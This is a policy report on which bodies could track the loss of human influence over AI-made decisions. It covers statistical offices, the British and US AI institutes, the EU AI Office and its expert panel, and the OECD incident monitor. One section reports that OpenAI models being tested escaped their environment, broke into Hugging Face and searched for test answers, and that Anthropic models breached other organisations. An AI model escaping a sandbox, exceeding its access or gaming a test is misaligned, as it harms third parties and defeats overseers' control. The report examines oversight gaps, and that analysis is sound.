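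International review was slow. The IMF took six years to censure Argentina, which meanwhile avoided closer scrutiny. By January 2013 the fund's regular review of the country's economy was 62 months late (IMF, 2013). In Greece, Eurostat accepted the revised deficit figure, but European supervision did much less to protect Georgiou. Asked about his trial in 2017, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission did not comment on national court cases but had made clear its views on the reliability of ELSTAT's data (Proto Thema, 2017). Georgiou applied to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2018 and waited almost eight years for the Greek conviction to be overturned.

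The most effective check in the United States was political. Republican senators' objections stopped Antoni's nomination, and an insider got the job. Such a check depends on politicians caring about the statistic. Many care about employment figures, but few would yet care about a measure of human influence.

### What this means for an AI monitor

Suppose a monitor reported that software had decided 70% of a ministry's benefit claims before an official looked at them, up from 40% two years earlier. The minister could reply that people had decided every claim, because officials wrote the rules the software follows, or object that the monitor did not count a brief glance as looking. Neither objection is absurd, and a government could use either to demand a more favourable definition. The price of a litre of milk is much harder to dispute.

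Outsiders would also find the figure harder to check. Cavallo needed only public websites, whereas the evidence on benefit claims would be in the ministry's own logs. Researchers could survey caseworkers or study appeals, but their estimates would be rough. If the true figure was 70%, they might be able to show that a claim of 20% was false, but probably not a claim of 60%. International comparison could help. Cavallo's results for Argentina were convincing largely because his method also worked in four other countries. If several countries asked the same questions about decisions, a suspicious result in one would be easier to spot.

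A new measure would probably need frequent revision, and revisions were Trump's pretext for dismissing Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A monitor could reduce the risk of its revisions being used the same way by announcing revision dates in advance and, whenever it changes a definition, publishing results under both the old and new definitions for a year or two. These steps would not fully protect it from a government willing to rewrite its mandate, and the US government has already renamed its AI Safety Institute.

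An embarrassing measure might attract less political pressure if few people know about it. Argentina offers some evidence. Its government published both a consumer price index and the GDP deflator, a broader measure of price changes that economists use to separate real growth from inflation. The two moved closely together until 2006, but from 2007 the deflator showed considerably more inflation than the consumer index. Cavallo argues that allowing this did the government little political damage because the media and the public rarely followed the deflator. The government also had another reason to allow it, since a deflator as low as the consumer index would have implied growth of over 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. Even so, the deflator showed less inflation than online prices did.

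Obscurity would protect a monitor from interference only for a time. If its figures began to influence elections or regulation, ministers would have the same reasons to interfere with them as with inflation figures. Until then, a little-known series would be easy to cut from the budget. The monitor's definitions, release dates and rules on dismissal should ideally be settled before it publishes anything that a government badly wants to suppress.

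## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each set up a government AI institute to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an attacker break into a computer network. Their staff know AI systems, and the companies that make them, far better than most statisticians do. Britain's institute has since begun to study how people use AI, and in June 2026 the British government added another institute to study AI's economic effects. None of these institutes can compel a company to hand over data.

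### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, crime and AI systems that escape control. A team called Human Influence studies how AI persuades people, deceives them or forms emotional bonds with them, but not how people influence AI.

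The Societal Resilience team, new in 2025, is closer to a monitor. Its job is to track how people and organisations use the most advanced AI and to give the government risk assessments. The agenda puts most weight on sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, from July 2025, sets out the team's four priorities. The last column of the table adds the nearest measure of human influence for each priority.

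| Priority | What the institute wants to prevent | Nearest measure of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical overreliance | Accidents or widespread failures where energy grids, supply chains or telecoms depend on AI decisions | How soon staff could take the decisions back |
| Emotional dependence | Manipulation and unhealthy attachment, especially among young and vulnerable people | How common and how deep relationships with AI are |
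| Fraud and crime | More convincing scams on a larger scale | None |
| Financial system instability | Crashes or cash shortages when the decisions of many AI agents interact | Share of transactions that take effect without a person's approval |

The institute chose risks that it thought it could track and that could lead to serious harm from current or near-term AI. These criteria favour risks that end in a visible event, such as a power cut or a market crash. Of these risks, critical overreliance is the closest to the loss of human influence, but the institute worries that an AI system people depend on might fail. If software ran an electricity grid perfectly while the engineers forgot how to run it themselves, there would be no accident to investigate.

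Beyond its priorities, the team planned to map which sectors, tasks and groups use advanced AI, including unapproved uses, and to build risk indicators that would show change over time. The map would be a good basis for measuring human influence if it also recorded whether a person approved each decision. So far the team has published little of this kind. The AI Security Institute's blog lists about 40 posts between February and late October 2026, most of them about testing models or making the tests secure. Only one, a study of the tools that AI agents use, tracked the spread of AI outside the institute over time. The blog may understate the team's work, since some of its assessments could go only to ministers.

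The institute also pays outsiders to study AI's effects on society. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects, or £4 million at most. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. Several projects directly concern human influence, including research on how automation affects operators' skills, the risks of AI in local government decisions, and AI agents in judicial decision making. The institute expected results within 12 months. A grant of that length can produce a way to measure human influence, but someone else would have to pay to repeat the measurement every year.

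### What the institute has measured

The institute's best-known social research concerns emotional use of AI. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the AI Security Institute asked a census-matched sample of 2,028 people in the UK how often they used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. It found that 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The daily figure is only about 80 people, too few to compare regions or age groups with much confidence. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten of the uses, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, so a monitor that watched only specialised companion apps would miss much of the activity.

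The survey measured use, and people can use something often without depending on it. For evidence of dependence, the institute examined what users posted on a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters, when the service stopped working. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour, and during one outage in June the number rose more than thirtyfold. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep. People who join such a forum are not typical, so the posts cannot show how common dependence is. But the method suits a monitor well, because an outage tests whether people can manage without a system, and the monitor does not have to rely on their guesses.

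A single survey cannot show a trend, and the institute has no special advantage in running one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes a survey of 2,000 adults in which a quarter of regular users looked to language models for meaningful conversation. DSIT, the government institute's parent department, also runs an official annual survey that asks about generative AI. For 2025–26, it reported that 83% of the generative AI users in its online sample had used it in a personal setting and 54% for work. Adding two or three questions on emotional use to that survey would produce a yearly series at little cost.

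The agent study made better use of the institute's technical skill. An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools, for example by sending an email or moving money. Many developers publish such tools on open websites using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 of these tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them automatically into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein estimated how much people used each kind from download counts, which were available for about 42,500 of the tools.

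Action tools rose from 27% of this estimated use to 65% in 16 months. Software development still accounted for 90% of downloads, but the number of published servers (bundles of tools) that could make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, according to the AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* The institute did this work with the Bank of England and has put monthly figures on a public dashboard.

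This is the nearest thing to a time series on human influence that either government's AI institutes have published, but it does not show whether people or agents make the decisions. Stein could see that someone had downloaded a tool but not whether an agent used it, and tools that companies build for their own staff do not appear in public listings. How freely an agent acts also depends on its settings. One accountant might approve every payment that an agent proposes, while another lets the agent pay any bill it receives. If both downloaded the same tool, they would look the same in the data. A monitor would need records of approvals to tell them apart, and the accountants' firms or their software suppliers hold those records.

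### Influence without a duty to respond

The institute has no power to regulate, so it relies on briefing officials, helping to write standards and advising AI companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with influence across government, partly through its people. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Such contacts may get a warning to the prime minister faster than a formal report would. But they depend on who holds office, and the public cannot tell whether ministers have ignored a private warning.

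The AI Security Institute keeps much of its work private for good reasons, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. It says in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies until it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That report does not name the models tested. Few of these reasons apply to figures on how often caseworkers overrule software. If the institute housed a monitor of human influence, the monitor would need its own rule to publish by default.

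The institute has been willing to publish bad news about itself. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This reflects well on its staff, but a minister could still block similar disclosures in future.

### The AI Economics Institute

The British government launched the AI Economics Institute on June 8, 2026. AI Economics Institute (2026) calls it the first government-backed body of its kind in the world. The Treasury and the technology department run it jointly and modelled it on the AI Security Institute. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the IMF. The institute will study how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, and develop scenarios for the economy.

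The AI Economics Institute's founding document describes it as "not a policy-setting body". The institute will supply evidence, and government departments will make the decisions. This separation is sensible because analysts have less reason to defend a policy they are not responsible for. However, the government has not required departments to respond to the institute's findings, so those findings could have no effect. The government's policy priorities will also shape the institute's research, according to its prospectus (AI Economics Institute, 2026). A government that wants firms to adopt AI quickly may never ask whether their staff still make the decisions.

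The institute will publish "selected analysis externally where it supports open debate", and it plans dashboards on AI adoption for use across government. That wording does not oblige it to publish embarrassing results or to continue a series. If ministers can see the dashboards but the public cannot, the institute will be advising the government rather than acting as a monitor.

The institute will rely largely on data that companies volunteer. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information about how they use AI at work. Companies that treat their staff well have more reason to join than a lender whose software rejects applicants without human review. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising to collaborate closely and share insights, "including by building on data and analysis already published by labs", but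 it does not specify any dataset they must provide. The institute will also explore using tax records and official statistics, which do not depend on AI companies' consent.

The prospectus still includes useful questions about how AI is changing the division of income between workers and owners of capital, and whether profits are becoming more concentrated. The answers would help test the claim that economies are coming to depend less on people. The prospectus also calls for evidence on how deeply firms have built AI into their operations. That evidence could include who has the final say in a decision, but none of the listed questions mentions this.

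### The American institute and its three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) described this as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, the centre also became industry's main point of contact within the government for testing and research.

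The centre's next change of name followed from the same "Super Intelligence" order that changed the Census Bureau's survey question. President Trump signed the order on September 29, 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It applies to official documents other than statutes, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its list of tasks stayed almost the same apart from the new term. Congress had never written the centre into law, so the president could rename it on his own authority.

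NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre's national security testing towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a recent example, a test of the risks models pose in chemistry. Testers can demonstrate such a risk in a laboratory by checking what a model helps people to do, but a gradual loss of human influence appears only when someone compares many workplaces over several years. The centre's one task that concerns society is to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems. Because the purpose of that task is to track international competition, the centre might count the American firms that use Chinese models without asking what those firms let the models decide.

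During 2026 the administration weakened the centre. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page section about the centre's testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two anonymous former officials who said that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money.

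The centre was still publishing in November 2026, when it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's abilities. But guidance on how to test does not replace test results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept to its release calendar after Trump fired its commissioner. The centre had no such calendar for its assessments, which made them easier to stop.

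The centre also had little say in the year's most important decisions about AI models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and the centre's head reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but the outcome depended mostly on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This account relies partly on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the centre's legal position, since no agency or company has to act on the centre's findings.

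Another order, from June 2026, gave the intelligence services a central role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard for models' cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside government checks the result. Secrecy may be necessary for this purpose, but a classified assessment cannot inform the public.

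Two proposals in Congress would make the centre harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June 2026, would write the centre's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft in mid-2026, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors of AI models. As Transformer describes them, neither would give the centre the job of studying who makes decisions in firms or public agencies.

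### Whether model testers should also monitor society

The first argument for widening these institutes' remits is their technical skill. Stein had to know where developers publish agent tools and what each tool allows an agent to do. The institute also got early evidence from that knowledge. An unofficial tool connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared online in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. The institute published its findings within weeks of collecting its last data, which is faster than a statistical office could have done if it needed months to approve a new survey question.

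The institutes also have working relationships with model developers, which hold much of the data on how AI is used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information for monitoring AI after its release: model use and integration, application use, and incidents and effects. Each developer sees only its own customers, but a government institute could combine figures from several companies. Some agreements already cover this kind of work, and the British institute's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, includes research on societal resilience. However, a developer may not know whether a bank's loan officer read the model's recommendation before accepting it. An institute would have to get that information from the bank, and its contacts in AI laboratories would be of little help there.

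Some researchers want the institutes to do more because they see nobody else doing the work. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) urged the British institute to monitor AI companions and consider whether the law covers them adequately. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that safety institutes have no mandate to monitor AI systems after deployment or to measure their effects on the people they score and serve. This describes the American centre well but overstates the case for Britain, where the Societal Resilience team has been told to monitor deployment. The gap matters because outside evaluations are also rare. In ten years of records from the Global South, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published outside evaluations of AI systems in use, against 234 known algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

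Dilution is a serious objection, particularly in the United States. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Assigning its staff to study benefits offices would take them away from work such as testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon. Even in Britain, urgent work tends to displace slow work. After its agents acted against real people, the institute had to investigate the incident and rebuild its security, and it could not have postponed that to finish a survey. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also deliberately concentrated on effects closely tied to advances in AI and left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects", and gradual disempowerment is a highly diffuse effect.

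Dependence on companies' goodwill creates a conflict that a separate monitor would not have. Suppose the British institute found that a company's customers almost never rejected its model's decisions. Publishing the figure could annoy the company, which might then give the institute less time to test its next model before release. The institute would have to weigh publication against its ability to find dangerous flaws, and it would probably choose to protect its testing. A legal right of access to models, like the one the EU has created, would reduce this pressure.

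Ministers also have a conflict of interest, because the department that runs the AI Security Institute promotes AI. The institute's agenda describes AI as central to the government's plans for growth and better public services. If the institute reported a loss of human control in those services, it would be criticising its own minister's programme. The British government has not interfered with the institute as openly as the Trump administration has with CAISI, but the institute has no published protection that would prevent a future minister from doing so.

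The British institute runs randomised trials and has surveyed nearly 2,500 voters, which weakens the objection that it lacks social scientists. It found that 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election, and in an experiment AI and ordinary internet search had almost the same effect on people's political knowledge. But its skills are in studying individuals, and to learn whether a caseworker dares to overrule software, researchers would need to spend time in the office and understand how managers judge staff. The institute says in its agenda that it will use interviews, case studies and field observation, but its published results so far rely much more on surveys, experiments and online data.

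Even a well-staffed institute would find the work difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that AI use and AI agents online are inherently hard to track, and that usage data raise privacy problems and do not easily reveal effects. These difficulties are a reason to use the institutes' technical staff, but not to make the institutes responsible for the official figures. The staff could work out how to count an agent's unapproved payments, and a statistical office could collect and publish the numbers. Britain may already have a channel for this, because the AI Economics Institute has committed in its prospectus to helping the Office for National Statistics improve its measurement of AI.

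## The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The EU AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The British and American institutes test models only with the companies' consent, whereas the AI Office can demand information under the EU's AI Act and fine a company that refuses. It also has a panel of 60 outside experts who can send it formal warnings. However, its strongest powers apply to the companies that build models, while most of the decisions that matter for human influence are made in the banks, firms and ministries that use them.

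### Powers over AI companies

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, makes the Office a "function" of the Commission, so the Office's legal powers are the Commission's. AI companies have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity, backed by fines.

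| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a company |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to the model itself and its source code |
| 93 | Order a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

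The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also end a case by accepting a company's promises and making them legally binding. McNeil (2026) writes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can interview company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

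The Office could use these powers to gather some evidence on human influence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Office's first requests covered "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has already estimated how many decisions its coding agent makes and how many its users make. The Office could ask every large AI company for the same estimate, calculated using the same method, which no voluntary scheme has achieved. But it would have to show that it needed the estimates to check compliance with the Act.

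The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, a Commission official said the AI safety team had 38 of the Office's 145 staff, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. McNeil reported that another 38 people were joining, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Christoph. The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the model-testing organisation METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight (The Irish Times, 2026).

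The Office is poorly protected from political pressure because the Commission has goals besides enforcing the Act. It wants European firms to adopt AI, and the Office itself recruits European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy. In July, when it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Commissioners considering a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic will have that threat in mind, whatever the Office's technical staff conclude.

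### Who sits on the scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. The European Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed the members on June 1, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Most work in universities, and the others come from independent research, civil society and bodies linked to the public sector. The Commission's list of members includes the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

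The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or the other countries in the European Economic Area, such as Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if enough qualified people apply. While they serve, members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that might compromise them, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. These rules do not stop someone from joining the panel straight from an AI company or going to work for one afterwards. A longer ban would offer more protection, but it might exclude many of the people who understand the most advanced models.

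The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and decides who leads each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre supply the secretariat, whose agreement the panel needs for its rules of procedure. The regulation allows the Commission to dismiss members only for breaking rules such as those on independence and confidentiality, but the Commission could decline to renew the term of a member who gave unwelcome advice.

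Pay may also subtly affect which problems members investigate. They can start work on a warning on their own initiative, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks the Office requests. A professor who suspects a slow and complicated problem would have to investigate it unpaid, alongside a full-time job.

By late November the panel had held two regular meetings and one special one. The special meeting, on October 9, covered cases in which companies had lost control of their models, how well people can still monitor models, and the prospect of AI that improves itself. The second regular meeting, on November 23, was the first that members attended in person. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they discussed initial work on model evaluations, cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A fifth area combines harmful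 manipulation with "socio-technical risks", which are problems that arise from how people and technology interact.

Human influence would fit into that fifth area. The Office also invited members to propose topics for future work, so the panel could take up the subject without a change to the law.

### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The procedure comes from *Article 90* of the Act and from the 2025 regulation.

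1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.
2. Members can start preparing an alert themselves. If the member leading a task needs documents from a company, a third of the panel (20 people) must authorise the request. The AI Office then decides whether to demand the documents, and must give the panel reasons if it refuses.
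3. More than half of the members, at least 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.
4. The alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons, along with any other information the panel considers relevant.
5. The Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks then start only when it has received that information.
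6. The Office either closes the alert or uses its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or order measures. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints three people to advise on the measures.

When the AI Office obtains documents from a company at the scientific panel's request, only the panel member leading the task and two other members may see them. The other 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert after reading only a summary of the evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes it harder to win a majority for any alert that relies on a company's internal data.

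The short two-week deadline is the procedure's best feature for linking alerts to action. Its weakness is that the regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents but not when it closes an alert, so the procedure falls short of "comply or explain". The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they reveal secrets, but the regulation contains no rule on publishing alerts. The Office could conceivably close an alert without the public learning of it. The Commission could fix both problems by amending its own regulation.

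The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work, updated in November, mention none. One likely reason is that the Office was already investigating the year's most obvious candidates for an alert, so a formal warning would have added little.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing their cybersecurity skills, and the models were looking for the answers to the test, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. They spent about four days inside Hugging Face's systems. On July 31 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

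The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, immediately criticized the EU's reaction, describing it to Soares as "silence". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, later said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

A Commission official told reporters on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission privately before they went public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). If so, the EU did not first learn of the intrusion from a company blog post, but it still relied on the companies to report it. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before anyone had traced the models to OpenAI, so the Commission could hardly have identified them without OpenAI's help.

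The Commission gained its powers two days after the official spoke, but the news agency dpa-AFX first reported formal requests to the two companies almost ten weeks later, on October 9 (*KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

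On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open that month or in January. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and generally does not cover testing before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. AI companies are also handing more of their own research to their models. If the exemption protects that work, the Office may be unable to demand records of who makes the decisions, which would limit what it can learn about human influence inside these companies.

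### Whether lost influence counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Capabilities are high-impact if they at least match those of the most advanced models (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that such a risk can also spread through the many products built on a model.

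Suppose a ministry lets a model decide benefit claims, and over several years its officials stop checking the results. The best argument that this is a systemic risk is that the definition of systemic risk refers to "society as a whole", which is broad enough to include people's influence over their own government. The risk also depends on the model's capabilities, since officials would not have trusted a much weaker model to decide claims. Carey, who criticizes the definition as open-ended, reads it as covering risks from a model's interaction with society, including the erosion of democratic processes. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk, it can consider how many registered users the model has as well as how capable it is.

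The argument against rests on the word "specific". Officials can defer just as readily to an old scoring program that contains no general-purpose model. How much influence they lose depends heavily on the ministry's deadlines, staffing and rules, which the model's maker does not control. The comparison with the most advanced models is also a problem, because a model may fall behind newer ones while more offices come to depend on it.

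Carey also points to a gap between models and the systems built on them. The Act's duties on systemic risk apply to the model, but the harm may appear only in a particular system, such as the ministry's claims software. The European Parliament and Council have since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Before its adoption, Christoph explained that the proposal would put the Office in charge of systems whose maker also built the underlying model. This would cover a company's own chatbot, but not software that a ministry's contractor built on another company's model.

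The case for relying on the panel's alerts to flag a loss of human influence is persuasive when a single model dominates, but weaker when the loss is spread across many organisations and models. If one model decided most benefit claims in ten member states, the panel could call that a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level and send an alert with supporting figures. If five companies' models shared the same claims equally, people would have lost just as much influence, but the panel would struggle to identify which model posed the risk.

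Financial regulators use a broader idea of systemic risk, and the EU has a separate body, the European Systemic Risk Board, to monitor it. Carey quotes a finance definition that covers breakdowns in an entire system "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". This definition suits gradual disempowerment better because it doesn't require tracing the whole loss to one company's product.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a broad reading less likely in practice. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A Commission statement quoted by McNeil lists similar risks but adds threats to fundamental rights. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed,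 but Meta has not.

In the code, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, which is narrower than a loss of human influence. A ministry that can still switch off its claims software has not lost control in this sense, even if none of its staff could decide a claim without the software. Companies are also expected to look for other systemic risks, but each company identifies these itself and has little reason to report that its customers can no longer manage without its product.

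The Act covers benefit claims more directly in its rules on high-risk uses, which also include credit scoring and recruitment (European Commission's *AI Act*). From December 2, 2027, certain organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the results to a national authority. The AI Office has drafted the form they must use and is accepting comments on it until January 15, 2027.

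A few added questions could make that form more useful for monitoring human influence than any of the Office's powers over models. It could include the business survey module's questions on reversing decisions and taking over from software, plus a new one on how many cases each official will review per day. Organisations complete the assessment before they use the system, so the answers would describe plans, although organisations must update the assessment if relevant details change. Statistical offices could later survey some of the same organisations to find out what happened in practice.

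## The OECD's AI observatory and incident monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a public observatory on AI policy and an automated count of AI incidents. Unlike the EU AI Office, it cannot demand documents from a company. Its main strength is that dozens of governments accept its definitions, since comparing human influence across countries would require a shared definition of it.

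### Who runs the observatory

The OECD AI Policy Observatory grew out of the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Since July 2024 the OECD has run this work jointly with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the partnership has 46 member countries plus the EU, and countries that join pay €20,000 a year.

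Member governments control the agenda through a Plenary, which meets at least twice a year and oversees the partnership's work programme and budget, according to the OECD's (2024) plan for the merger. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups can attend and speak but not vote. The incident monitor also receives private financial support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and Microsoft's cloud service processes its data.

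The observatory's Policy Navigator describes AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and governments supply some of the entries. For example, a national contact point added the entry *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (OECD, 2026), and an OECD analyst updated it nine days later. Governments have good reason to list a new AI strategy but little reason to mention gaps in oversight, such as a benefits office where nobody checks the software.

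Governments can use all this on the public website, but they see the OECD's work earlier, in its committees. National officials discussed the OECD's 2025 framework for reporting AI incidents at two meetings before the partnership approved it. Officials who helped shape a definition are probably more likely to use it, though nothing obliges them to.

### From news article to counted incident

The observatory's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) counts two things. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

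- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

AIM finds AI incidents and hazards in news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process AIM has used since November 2024.

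1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes only the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
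3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
4. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, reads three articles from leading outlets and writes a title, a summary and labels such as the country and type of harm.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the count rises by one.

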